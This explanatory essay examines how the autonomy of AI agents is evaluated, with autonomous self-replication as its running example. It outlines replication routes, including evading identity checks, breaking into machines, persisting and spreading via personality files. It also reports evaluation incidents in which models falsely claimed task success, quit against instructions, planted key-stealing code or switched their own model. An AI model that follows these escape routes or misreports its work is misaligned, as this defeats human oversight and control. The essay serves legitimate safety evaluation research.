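# Assessing the autonomy of AI agents: one capability at a time or the system as a whole

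## What is rated when an AI agent's autonomy is assessed

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run code, use websites, send messages and work towards a goal over many steps. Its autonomy is the extent to which it does this without a person directing or approving each step, and some scales divide autonomy into levels. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers test agents for kinds of autonomy that could be dangerous, above all the ability to keep running and spreading outside human control. Companies use the results to help decide whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it. Testers can examine separate abilities one at a time, such as copying a model's files to a new machine or earning money. Or they can rate the complete agent, by setting it whole tasks or by summing up its performance in a single score.

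An agent may be able to rent a server and start a language model on it, but be unable to get past an identity check. Some models came close to this profile in 2025, in tests for *RepliBench*, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The models navigated the websites of cloud-computing providers, set up servers of a suitable size and handled cryptocurrency payments. They failed completely at a simulated "know your customer" check, the procedure banks and other firms use to verify a new client's identity. To pass, a model had to produce a fake identity card and a matching selfie, and often it drew a crude card with a few lines of image-editing code. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that by October 2026 stronger models could copy themselves from start to finish in simplified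 tests. The earlier profile is still a useful example because the agent lacks so little of what it needs to copy itself.

An agent that can configure a server but cannot pass an identity check may be rated autonomous or not, depending on the test. It would pass a test that covers only renting and configuring a server. If it had no accounts and had to set up a working copy of itself on a new server, it would fail, at least where the provider requires identification. An average over many tests could give it a high score and hide this failure. The identity check also wouldn't come up if a company connected the agent to its own cloud account, because an employee would already have completed it.

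### Model, scaffold, agent and permissions

The model is the trained network. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it turns an input into an output, so copying the weights copies the model. On its own, a model only produces text or other output. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The agent is the model, scaffold and tools together.

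*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop used by four agents built at METR, a research organisation then named ARC Evals. The scaffold sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of the kinds of action available. The model replies with its next action, optionally after writing out some reasoning. The scaffold carries out the action on a virtual machine, for instance by running a command or opening a web page, adds the action and its outcome to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the agent returns an answer or gets stuck. One of the agents put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a minimal scaffold. Another put GPT-4 in a scaffold that could also browse the web and hand subtasks to new subagents. These are different agents built on the same underlying model, and their scores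 may differ.

A test of autonomy tests one particular agent, and evaluators have to infer from the results what other agents built on the same model could do. Kinniment and colleagues warn that their results put no upper bound on the risk from a model, since further training, a better scaffold or custom tools might each produce a more dangerous agent.

What an agent can do also depends on its deployment. Its permissions are the actions, accounts and resources that a particular deployment lets it use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025), written at the evaluation group Apollo Research, separates affordances, the resources and openings that the environment offers, from permissions in the narrow sense of authorisation to use them. For example, an agent may have a connection to a social media site and read the posts there, yet lack authorisation to publish any. Affordances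 and authorisation jointly limit an agent, and for most purposes the word "permissions" can cover both.

A capability is something an agent can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Definitions of capability vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. Stix and colleagues define it as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and ample resources, which may be far more than it does in ordinary use. Under this second definition, an agent that fails a test may still have the capability, so the tester has to show that the conditions were good enough.

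Propensity tests measure what an agent is inclined to do. In September 2026 UK AISI published one that used simulations to compare how often GPT-6 Astra and earlier OpenAI models carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on). Capability tests try to exclude inclination, so when the METR agents refused a task, human overseers rewrote the refusal as a sentence announcing a plan and let the run continue. Bengio and colleagues treat capability, propensity and an enabling deployment environment as three separate conditions that would all have to hold before people lost control of an AI system. Testing whether an agent can forge an identity card addresses only the capability condition.

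### From a test result to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model, usually inside an agent, can do something that would raise the risk of serious harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes how developers commonly run one. They begin with threat modelling, in which they work with outside experts to write scenarios of how harm could occur, identify what an AI system would have to contribute, and build tests for that contribution. Then they compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company's safety policy defines in advance as intolerable without safeguards. If a model is below the threshold, the developer can treat its risk as low enough without safeguards. If a model reaches it, some policies prescribe a set of safeguards, while others call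 for a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

The tests vary in how much of the scenario they cover. A developer may show that a new model is no more capable than an older one already on the market and judged safe. If the developer cannot show this, a bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability whose absence would block the harm, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory procedures for making biological weapons. A threat simulation runs a substantial part of the scenario from end to end, so it does not depend on experts having picked the right bottleneck. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the line between a bottleneck assessment and a simulation is not always precise.

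All these results depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or training. In the RepliBench runs, UK AISI saw models report a task as finished without having done anything, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and stop early against instructions. A low score from such a run is weak evidence about ability. For UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, evaluators spent two weeks improving one agent's scaffold (its prompts, tools and structure), and its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points with the same underlying model. One clean success is enough to show that an agent can do something, but to show that it cannot, evaluators must make it plausible that no better prompt or tool would have changed the outcome.

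### Autonomous replication

The ability that evaluators have broken down most explicitly is autonomous replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. The longer name, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), adds that the system can cope when circumstances change. For Kinniment and colleagues, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

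- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

They single out this ability because it would make every other limit harder to set. Once copies are spreading outside human control, an evaluator has to consider what the system might achieve with years of running time and thousands or millions of instances, some of which could be working on better scaffolds or more capable successors.

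Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left breaking out of the developer's computers off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if the weights were leaked or stolen, in which case the agent would not need to escape. UK AISI divides the ability differently, into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining resources (money or computing power), replicating onto new machines, and persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods. This division counts stealing the weights as part of the ability and has no separate category for adaptation. The identity check from the opening case falls under resources, since an agent without a human accomplice would need to pass one to use the ordinary financial system.

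An agent may not need every part on either list. Zhou and Freeman describe a self-spreading program that carries its weights with it, or downloads them again from a public site, and runs on hardware it has broken into. Such a program does not have to steal weights from a developer or buy computing power, and it would probably never face an identity check.

The word "itself" is also somewhat ambiguous. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical user who tells her agent, built with the OpenClaw software, to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her credentials to create a server, fetches the OpenClaw code, copies over the files that hold its personality and starts the new instance. The new agent has the same character and much the same goals as the original. By METR's definition this is not replication, because the agent has not installed its own model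 anywhere. The difference might matter less to anyone trying to shut down a troublesome agent.

### What a rating can describe

The smallest unit rated is a single function or step. A component evaluation tests it in isolation, usually from a clean starting state. RepliBench consists of 20 families of such tests. In one, the agent must open a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it must copy weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. A critical function is one that would matter most for harm if the agent performed it unsupervised, such as copying out its own weights or acquiring resources.

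An end-to-end evaluation rates an agent on a complete task. The agent must carry out every step by itself and deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. The task's designers decide how much the task includes. Kinniment and colleagues specify each of theirs by the instructions to the agent, the preparation of its environment, the actions that a human overseer will intercept or simulate, and the criteria for full or partial success. In one task, the agent had to install GPT-J, a freely available language model, on a rented server. The evaluators supplied the cloud account, so the task left out opening one, the stage at which a provider might ask for identification.

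A whole-system rating gives the complete agent one level or score across functions. Some of these ratings cover a wider range of abilities than others. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, sets models five tasks of rising difficulty and rates each model from 0 to 5 for replication and for persistence, so it summarises the agent within one area of risk. A time horizon is broader, because the tasks used to measure it may have nothing to do with replication. It is the length of task, measured by how long the work takes a skilled human, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

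The widest units that can be rated include the agent's surroundings. One is a deployment, meaning an agent with particular permissions in a particular job. Stix and colleagues compare a military that uses an AI system only to scan and transliterate archival documents with one that uses a system for targeting. A malfunction would have far graver consequences in the second case, but an evaluator who tested only the model could miss the difference. An even wider unit is a company, rated on what all its agents could do together with the accounts, money and staff around them.

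### Which unit supports which conclusion

Evaluators draw different conclusions from these ratings. A developer may want to claim that no agent built on its model could replicate, while a customer may only want to know whether one agent, with the permissions it is about to receive, is safe to switch on. Which unit of assessment supports which conclusion is partly a question of validity. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) ask whether each study they review measures the ability it names, whether it covers that ability's full scope, and whether its findings carry over to real deployments. A test of the identity check might measure that ability well but cover only a small part of replication. An end-to-end test covers more, but it may still take place on a network unlike any an agent would encounter outside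 the laboratory.

Another reason it is hard to assess a whole system from its individual capabilities is that, according to Stix and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on which capabilities a system would need to cause a loss of control, how those capabilities would add up, or at what level each becomes dangerous.

Either approach can give false reassurance, by missing a danger that is present, or a false alarm, by reporting one that is absent. Separate tests give a false alarm when an agent passes all of them but cannot string the steps together. They give false reassurance when the agent fails a step that it could bypass or that a person could perform for it. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues acknowledge in the *RepliBench* paper that human assistance might close the remaining gaps. When the whole system is rated, an agent that fails a task at one step can get the same score as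 an agent that can do none of it, even though the next model may manage that step. A middling overall score can hide one critical function at which the agent excels, and a high score can come mostly from harmless skills.

A developer assessing the agent that can rent a server but cannot prove its identity would want to know how much safer the failed identity check makes the agent, and for how long. A firm about to give that agent its own cloud account has to ask a different question, because the agent will not have to pass the check.

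## Is autonomy a property of a machine or of its functions?

Giving an agent its own cloud account changes what it can do without changing its model or scaffold. Someone who calls an agent "highly autonomous" could therefore be describing the machine, some of its functions, or the arrangement between the machine and the people around it. Engineers and lawyers working on undersea robots, cars and weapons faced this ambiguity before language models existed. They reached different answers, partly because they wanted ratings for different purposes.

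In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles, described an early scale that assigns the whole human-machine system one of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves, and one level higher it acts unless the human vetoes the action in time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

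*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each class has its own level of automation, so a system is described by four levels instead of one. A collision-warning system in an aircraft collects and analyses data by itself and recommends a climb, but leaves the flying to the pilot. An autopilot that holds a heading the pilot chose has a low level for decisions and a high level for action. Averaging the levels could give these two systems similar scores. The four classes are rather coarse for AI agents, though, since "carrying the action out" covers both renaming a file and wiring money abroad.

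### Levels for cars and military vehicles

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually known as J3016, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The level applies to whichever feature is in use. The standard gives the example of a single vehicle with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 automated parking. Its owner can also drive it at Level 0. The car itself has no level, and SAE International advises against calling a vehicle automated or autonomous.

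Each level describes how the driver and the automated feature divide the task of driving. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver still monitors the road. At Level 3, the feature does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the feature can bring the car to a safe state without that person's help, though it may work only on certain roads or in certain weather. A single number can describe this division because engineers know the parts of the driving task in advance.

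SAE International's levels of driving automation do not measure how well the system or the driver performs. SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns one according to the design. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. At Level 3, the person expected to be ready to take over keeps that role even after falling asleep at the wheel.

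In the same period, US military planners were using autonomy levels to guide the development of unmanned vehicles. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, urged the Pentagon to abandon the levels. An unmanned vehicle performs many functions, some with a human in the loop and some without, so it can be at several levels at once. The division of work between human and computer also changes during a mission. A drone might follow its route and return to base by itself when it loses contact, while people choose what it photographs and interpret the pictures. The board wanted designers to state which functions belong to the computer and which to a human, for each phase of the mission and for each role from vehicle operator to mission commander.

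The Defense Science Board's argument only partly supports rating functions separately. The board also complained that work on levels had produced designs that offered specific functions but lacked "overall resilient capability", so the armed forces needed extra staff to fill the gaps. It attributed autonomy to the combination of people and machine that carries out a mission. For AI agents, this reasoning would support assessing both functions and whole deployments, and would count against assigning a single level to the machine alone. But the board wanted the military to make more use of autonomy, and a list of functions that helps a designer may not be the right list for assessing harm.

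### Critical functions in weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2016) defined an autonomous weapon as one "with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that after a person activates such a weapon, information from its sensors triggers the use of force based on a general target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. A weapon does not meet this definition if its autonomy is limited to navigation or to locking on to a target that someone has already chosen.

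By this definition, a landmine is an autonomous weapon, but a drone that flies itself for hours is not if a person picks the target and orders the strike. The sophistication of the machine makes no difference. The ICRC concentrates on these two functions because they are the most directly relevant to legal obligations and ethical concerns. The law of armed conflict requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a weapon that selects its own target may strike something that no person has specifically assessed.

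Sari (2026) notes that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons uses nearly the same test. However, Hayir's *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* describes competing definitions based on how a weapon interacts with humans or how complex its technology is, and finds that no approach has the approval of all states.

The critical functions identify which weapons the ICRC is talking about, but they don't show how dangerous each one is. Mines and the systems ships use to shoot down incoming missiles both select and engage targets. Militaries generally use the ship systems against military objects, mostly where no civilians are present, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. They have used mines with far fewer restrictions, and with consequences for civilians that the ICRC calls unacceptable. Much of the difference in harm comes from the circumstances in which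 the weapons are used.

Evaluators of AI agents do something similar when they single out copying weights or acquiring resources, but their job is harder than the weapons lawyers'. A strike is an identifiable event, and the law already attaches duties to it, whereas replication is a chain of events that can take several routes. For example, the self-spreading program that Zhou and Freeman describe would make acquiring money much less critical than it first appears.

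### Scales for AI agents

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, finds that autonomy scales can be based on an agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role towards its user, or the user's role towards the agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, take the last approach. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They illustrate the levels with a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the request, model, tools and computer fixed and varying only the user's role.

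| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests queries and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share a plan and divide the tasks; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views; the user can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only for such things as passwords, obstacles it cannot resolve and consent to consequential actions |
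| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs or switch it off |

Only the user's part differs between the rows, so a level on this scale describes a product's design and leaves out what the agent's tools could do. Feng and colleagues use a separate term, agency, for the capacity to act intentionally, which a richer set of tools increases. Anyone rating an agent's danger needs to know both its autonomy and its agency. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency.

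Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5. If it falls short, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, as at Level 4. In later rounds the user gives advice and then more direct help until the agent passes. The agent's level reflects the least help it needs to pass.

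This procedure is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. If a developer built an agent to run entirely unsupervised and it failed half its tasks, it would receive a low level because it needed help, even though its design gives the user nothing to do. Raising the required success rate could lower its level further, even if nobody changed the agent. The single level also doesn't show whether the agent needed help with an identity check or with something trivial. To find out, the evaluator would have to check the user's logs, which the procedure does produce.

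*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how far the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. Generality runs from agents that do one specialised task to agents that can move between domains. Together, the grades form an "agentic profile". The profile could separate a system that controls a power station in pursuit of one fixed objective from a chatbot that can discuss anything but change very little, a difference that a single level might blur. But all four dimensions describe the whole agent rather than particular functions such as copying weights or earning money, so two agents could have identical profiles even if only one of them can replicate.

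A third method assesses an agent's code without running the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score the agent's orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that runs the model and its tools, for impact and oversight. They demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a software framework for building agents, and on selected applications. Inspecting code costs less than running tests, and it avoids the risk of a dangerous agent doing damage during a test. It also comes closest to rating permissions directly, because developers often write them into the code.

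Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it misses how the user and the agent interact. The code may require the user to approve an action, but it does not show whether users read what they approve. It also does not determine how often the model will stop to ask a question or whether the model can finish the job.

### Ability and permission

These scales differ partly because some mix what an agent is able to do with what it is permitted to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". That definition doesn't mention permission, but permission can still affect whether an agent succeeds by changing its circumstances. For example, an agent with no cloud account will fail whenever it tries to rent a server.

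*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey et al., Apollo Research, 2023) distinguishes absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities. Absolute capabilities are what a system could do given whatever tools and access would help. Contextual capabilities are what it can do in its present situation. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its present abilities to change that situation. For an agent that can configure servers but has no account, starting a copy of itself on a rented machine is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. It would also be a reachable capability if the agent could persuade a user to lend it an account. Withholding a permission therefore protects people only as long as the agent cannot obtain it another way.

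Suppose a company builds two products on the same model, with the same tools. One requires the user to approve every purchase and every message to an outsider, while the other lets the agent do both without approval. A test of whether the agent can open a cloud account should give much the same result for both products, and the model's developer needs that result because it cannot foresee every product that others will build. The company also needs to know about the approvals, because the second product can make a mistaken purchase before the user has a chance to stop it. Any single autonomy level for the model would misdescribe at least one of the products.

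The approvals may also make less difference than the levels suggest. Feng and colleagues point out that a safety framework could treat a Level 5 agent as more dangerous than a Level 4 agent because only the Level 5 agent earns revenue by itself. If the Level 4 agent needs only one simple approval from a user to do the same, the risks are similar.

A highly capable agent that must ask before every action has low autonomy on the scale of user roles. That describes the deployment correctly, but how much safety it brings depends on how the requirement is enforced and whether the user pays attention. The agent cannot simply skip the step if the scaffold blocks unapproved commands, but if the developer has only instructed the model to ask, the safeguard depends on the model's compliance. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" and about misaligned agents that gradually persuade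 an inattentive user to approve risky actions. A sleeping driver at Level 3 poses much the same problem, and the assigned level would not reveal it in either case.

Users can also change the setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them had probably moved from approving actions to watching for problems. Still, an agent that needs approval one day may not need it the next, without any change to the model or new evaluation.

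The same study has some evidence that ability alone does not determine how independently agents work. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic argues that if better models were the only cause, the figure should have jumped with each release, but it rose smoothly. Growing trust and more ambitious tasks may explain part of the rise. Duration is an imperfect measure, since a faster model finishes sooner without being less independent.

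The model's developer still has to count the agent that always asks as highly capable, because someone who stole the weights could run them in a scaffold that never asks.

### Rating one action at a time

Anthropic's study also rated individual tool calls, the smallest unit available. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 calls from the company's public API, through which customers' own software uses Claude. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, given the accompanying instructions and conversation. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

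Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When its researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The estimates could also be too low, because customers may review an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic cannot observe.

Ratings at this scale show patterns that a single level for each agent would hide. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the calls in very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. In one group of calls, agents planted code for stealing access keys and disguised it as ordinary software features. This group had an average risk score of 6.0 and an autonomy score of 8.0. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls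 came from security evaluations, but it could not tell these apart from real use.

The method's main weakness is that Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session, so it cannot see the combined effect of an agent's actions. Creating a server, copying a file and starting a program are each ordinary and reversible, but together they could amount to an agent setting up a copy of itself.

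The percentages are also shares of calls, so an agent that edits a file a hundred times counts a hundred times. If every job took 125 calls and exactly one of them was irreversible, the irreversible share would be 0.8%, as in Anthropic's sample, even though every job included an irreversible action. Real jobs surely vary more than this, but the low figure does not show that irreversible actions are rare per task or per agent.

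### The case for a single level

If each function is rated separately, someone still has to decide how much each rating counts. A company might choose the weights that suit it, and two companies' lists may be impossible to compare. A single level for the whole system fixes the weights in advance. SAE International's reasons for standardising its levels of driving automation include clarifying the driver's role, helping legislators decide what a law covers, and saving time in communication. It is hard to imagine a statute built on a profile with twenty entries, but some US states define an autonomous vehicle in terms that correspond roughly to Level 3 or above.

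*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' internally built agents into risk tiers, cites the driving levels as a precedent. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones. A firm with hundreds of agents needs a quick way to decide which to examine first, and the user's role is easier to establish than everything an agent could do.

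However, the precedent is weaker than it looks, because SAE International defines its levels as roles within one well-understood task, and an AI agent has no such fixed task. The levels in J3016 are also categories, not a ranking, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and a feature's level is not a reason to call it unsafe. A scheme that tightens controls as the level rises adds the assumption that risk grows with independence, which is reasonable when other things are equal. But a rule based on the level alone would put stricter controls on the unsupervised calculator than on an agent that can delete a company's records after one careless click.

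Level numbers are not comparable between scales, so a rule that mentions a level has to name the scale. *Defining AI Agents* sets out the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which the "consultant" is the AI, at Level 2. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, at Level 3.

A single autonomy level can keep much of its simplicity if it applies to a particular configuration of an agent. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then apply again, though the body could approve minor updates quickly. This would suit customers but probably burden developers who change their prompts and tools every week. A certificate also would not show what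 the same model could do in someone else's scaffold with the approval steps removed, which can only be learned from a test of ability.

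## Ruling out a danger by testing each capability it needs

A developer can release a model with few safeguards against a particular harm if it can show that no agent built on the model could cause that harm. Testing for the harm directly is seldom an option, because nobody should let an agent loose on the internet to find out whether it spreads. Evaluators can instead work out which capabilities the harm requires and look for one that the agent lacks. This reasoning is an inability argument, and it has three premises:

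1. The harm requires every capability on a certain list.
2. The agent fails a test of one of these capabilities, even though evaluators have tried hard to bring out its best performance.
3. The test is no harder than the real step it stands for.

An agent cannot cause a harm if the harm requires a certain capability, any agent with that capability would pass a given test, and the agent cannot pass that test. For example, suppose that replication requires an agent to pass an identity check, and that any agent able to pass a real check would also pass a simulated one. An agent that cannot pass the simulated check then cannot replicate, however good it is at configuring servers.

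Let H mean that the agent can cause the harm, C₁ to Cₙ that it has each of the required capabilities, and Tᵢ that it can pass the test of capability i. From H → (C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ), Cᵢ → Tᵢ and ¬Tᵢ, it follows that ¬Cᵢ and hence ¬H, so a single failed test can support a claim that the agent is safe. Passing every test does not establish that the agent is dangerous, because neither conditional's converse has to hold. An agent may pass an easy test and then fail the real step, or it may manage every step separately but never complete them in sequence.

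### Fault trees

Agents can often get what they need in more than one way, so a plain list of capabilities is too simple for most harms. Evaluators can track the alternatives with a fault tree, a type of diagram that dates from the 1960s at Bell Labs, according to *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023). Engineers use fault trees to study how small failures in cars, aircraft and nuclear plants lead to large ones. The large failure, such as a car losing its brakes, is at the top, and branches connected by gates trace it back to basic events, called leaves, such as a snapped cable. An AND gate passes an event upwards only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate needs just one. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) also describes gates that need at least k of their N inputs.

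When evaluators apply fault tree analysis to a dangerous capability, they put the harm at the top and make each leaf something the agent can or cannot do, so what an engineer would call a failure is a success by the agent. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees to analyse how an extremely capable AI might cause a disaster, years before there were language-model agents to test for the capabilities at the leaves.

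One failed leaf under an AND gate blocks that gate, whatever the other inputs. If there are only AND gates between the leaf and the top, the harm cannot occur. If there is an OR gate on the way, another branch may still get through. Consider a simplified tree for replication. The agent must obtain its weights (W), install itself on a machine (I) and keep running there (P). To get the machine, it can either pay for one (B) and pass the provider's identity check (K), or break into one (X):

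replication = W AND I AND P AND ((B AND K) OR X)

A minimal cut set is a set of leaves that together are sufficient for the top event, but would not be if any one were removed. This tree has two, {W, I, P, B, K} for renting a machine and {W, I, P, X} for breaking into one. An agent that fails the identity check cannot rent a machine but might still break into one. An agent that cannot keep itself running is blocked either way, because P belongs to both sets. One failed leaf rules out the harm only if it belongs to every minimal cut set. Otherwise, evaluators need several failures that together block every set.

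### RepliBench

UK AISI designed RepliBench with a modified fault tree. The researchers started with their four required capabilities, from obtaining weights to persistence, and broke each down into parts they could test. One of the resulting 20 task families tests whether the agent can deploy copies of itself across a network of machines, and whether a copy can then do the same. Another tests whether the agent can follow a fixed specification to build a system for controlling a network of machines.

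In spring 2025 UK AISI published results for seven models. The best model had a pass@10 score (the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds) above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when only the hardest variants counted. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them reaches 50%, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52. Such a lenient measure suits an argument that a model lacks a capability, because an agent trying to spread could often try again, but a high score does not mean that the agent is reliable.

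Besides failing the identity check, the models struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments from scratch and to get weights past the more realistic defences. Their failures to set up lasting deployments were probably better evidence of safety than the failed identity check. They could already handle cryptocurrency, so they could have avoided the check by using a provider that accepted it and asked for no identification, whereas a replicating agent has no obvious way around the need to stay online.

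Based on its account of what replication involves, UK AISI concluded that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". It said it was not claiming that "success on all component tasks guarantees end-to-end replication capability". AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also points out that a perfect score would not mean that a model would try to replicate spontaneously.

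UK AISI reports that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves and staying online. Since Zhou and Freeman report complete self-copying in simplified tests by October 2026, the spring 2025 scores can no longer support an inability argument about the strongest models.

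### Routes missing from the tree

If the analysis omits a route to the harm, the agent looks safer than it is. Each alternative route is another input to an OR gate, so adding one can only make the harm easier to reach. Omitting a capability that the harm requires makes the agent look more dangerous than it is, which mostly leads the developer to be more cautious than necessary.

RepliBench lists obtaining the model's weights as one of four required capabilities, but some agents could spread without the weights. The hypothetical OpenClaw agent that copies itself moves only its personality files, because it uses a company's hosted model over the internet. Those files take up about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. With its user's cloud login or credit card, the agent may not have to earn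 money or prove its identity either. Being unable to steal weights from a well-defended computer would not stop it. The full RepliBench paper allows for such agents under the label "API only", but the institute's list of what replication requires has no separate branch for them.

An agent that spreads in this way depends on the company hosting its model, which could cut it off, but the agent might then move to another model. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported that the testing lab Irregular had seen an agent change its own underlying model without being told to. Such agents would still probably be less dangerous than a powerful model whose weights were running beyond anyone's control, and might be more like a computer virus.

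Whether an agent needs the weights therefore depends on how the evaluators define the harm. An inability argument can correctly rule out the escape of a developer's model without ruling out the spread of agents.

Other shortcuts affect the remaining branches. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which agents copied weights onto machines they had broken into, which required no purchase or identity check. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testing models one at a time can miss what they could do in combination, for instance if one is good at generating ideas and another at carrying them out. Two models that each fail the test for a different leaf could together have every capability on the tree.

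Persistence is harder to do without, but it may not be essential. If a program spreads faster than people can remove it, no single copy has to last long. The tree would then need a branch for rapid spread, and an agent's failure to keep one server running for weeks would no longer rule out the danger.

To show that a capability is necessary, evaluators have to know that they have found every route to the danger. For misuse, they have to think of everything that malicious people would think of, which is difficult but gives them a standard to meet. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that the standard is much harder to meet for an AI system acting on its own, because it may notice routes that no human has considered. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that researchers often dispute the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios as well as the numbers in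 them. Nuclear engineers drawing a fault tree can examine the reactor's pipes and valves, but evaluators drawing one for an AI agent have to imagine much of what it might do. The claim that a capability is necessary will therefore usually be the least secure of the three premises.

### Failures that do not show inability

Task avoidance in the RepliBench runs ranged from false reports of success to skipping important subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. A model that refuses to forge an identity card may still be able to forge one. If an evaluator counts the refusal as a failed attempt, the argument that the model is unable to do the task depends on its unwillingness, which someone with the weights could change by further training.

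Developers can reduce this problem by testing versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "low-refusal models". They can also train the model on the task. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to arguing that advanced AI is safe, describes a method in which human testers carry out the task, record what they did, and fine-tune the model on the recordings. If the model still fails, evaluators have better grounds for thinking that it lacks the ability, but they cannot be sure. The training may have used too few examples or gone wrong, or the model may be able to complete the task by a different method from the one in the recordings.

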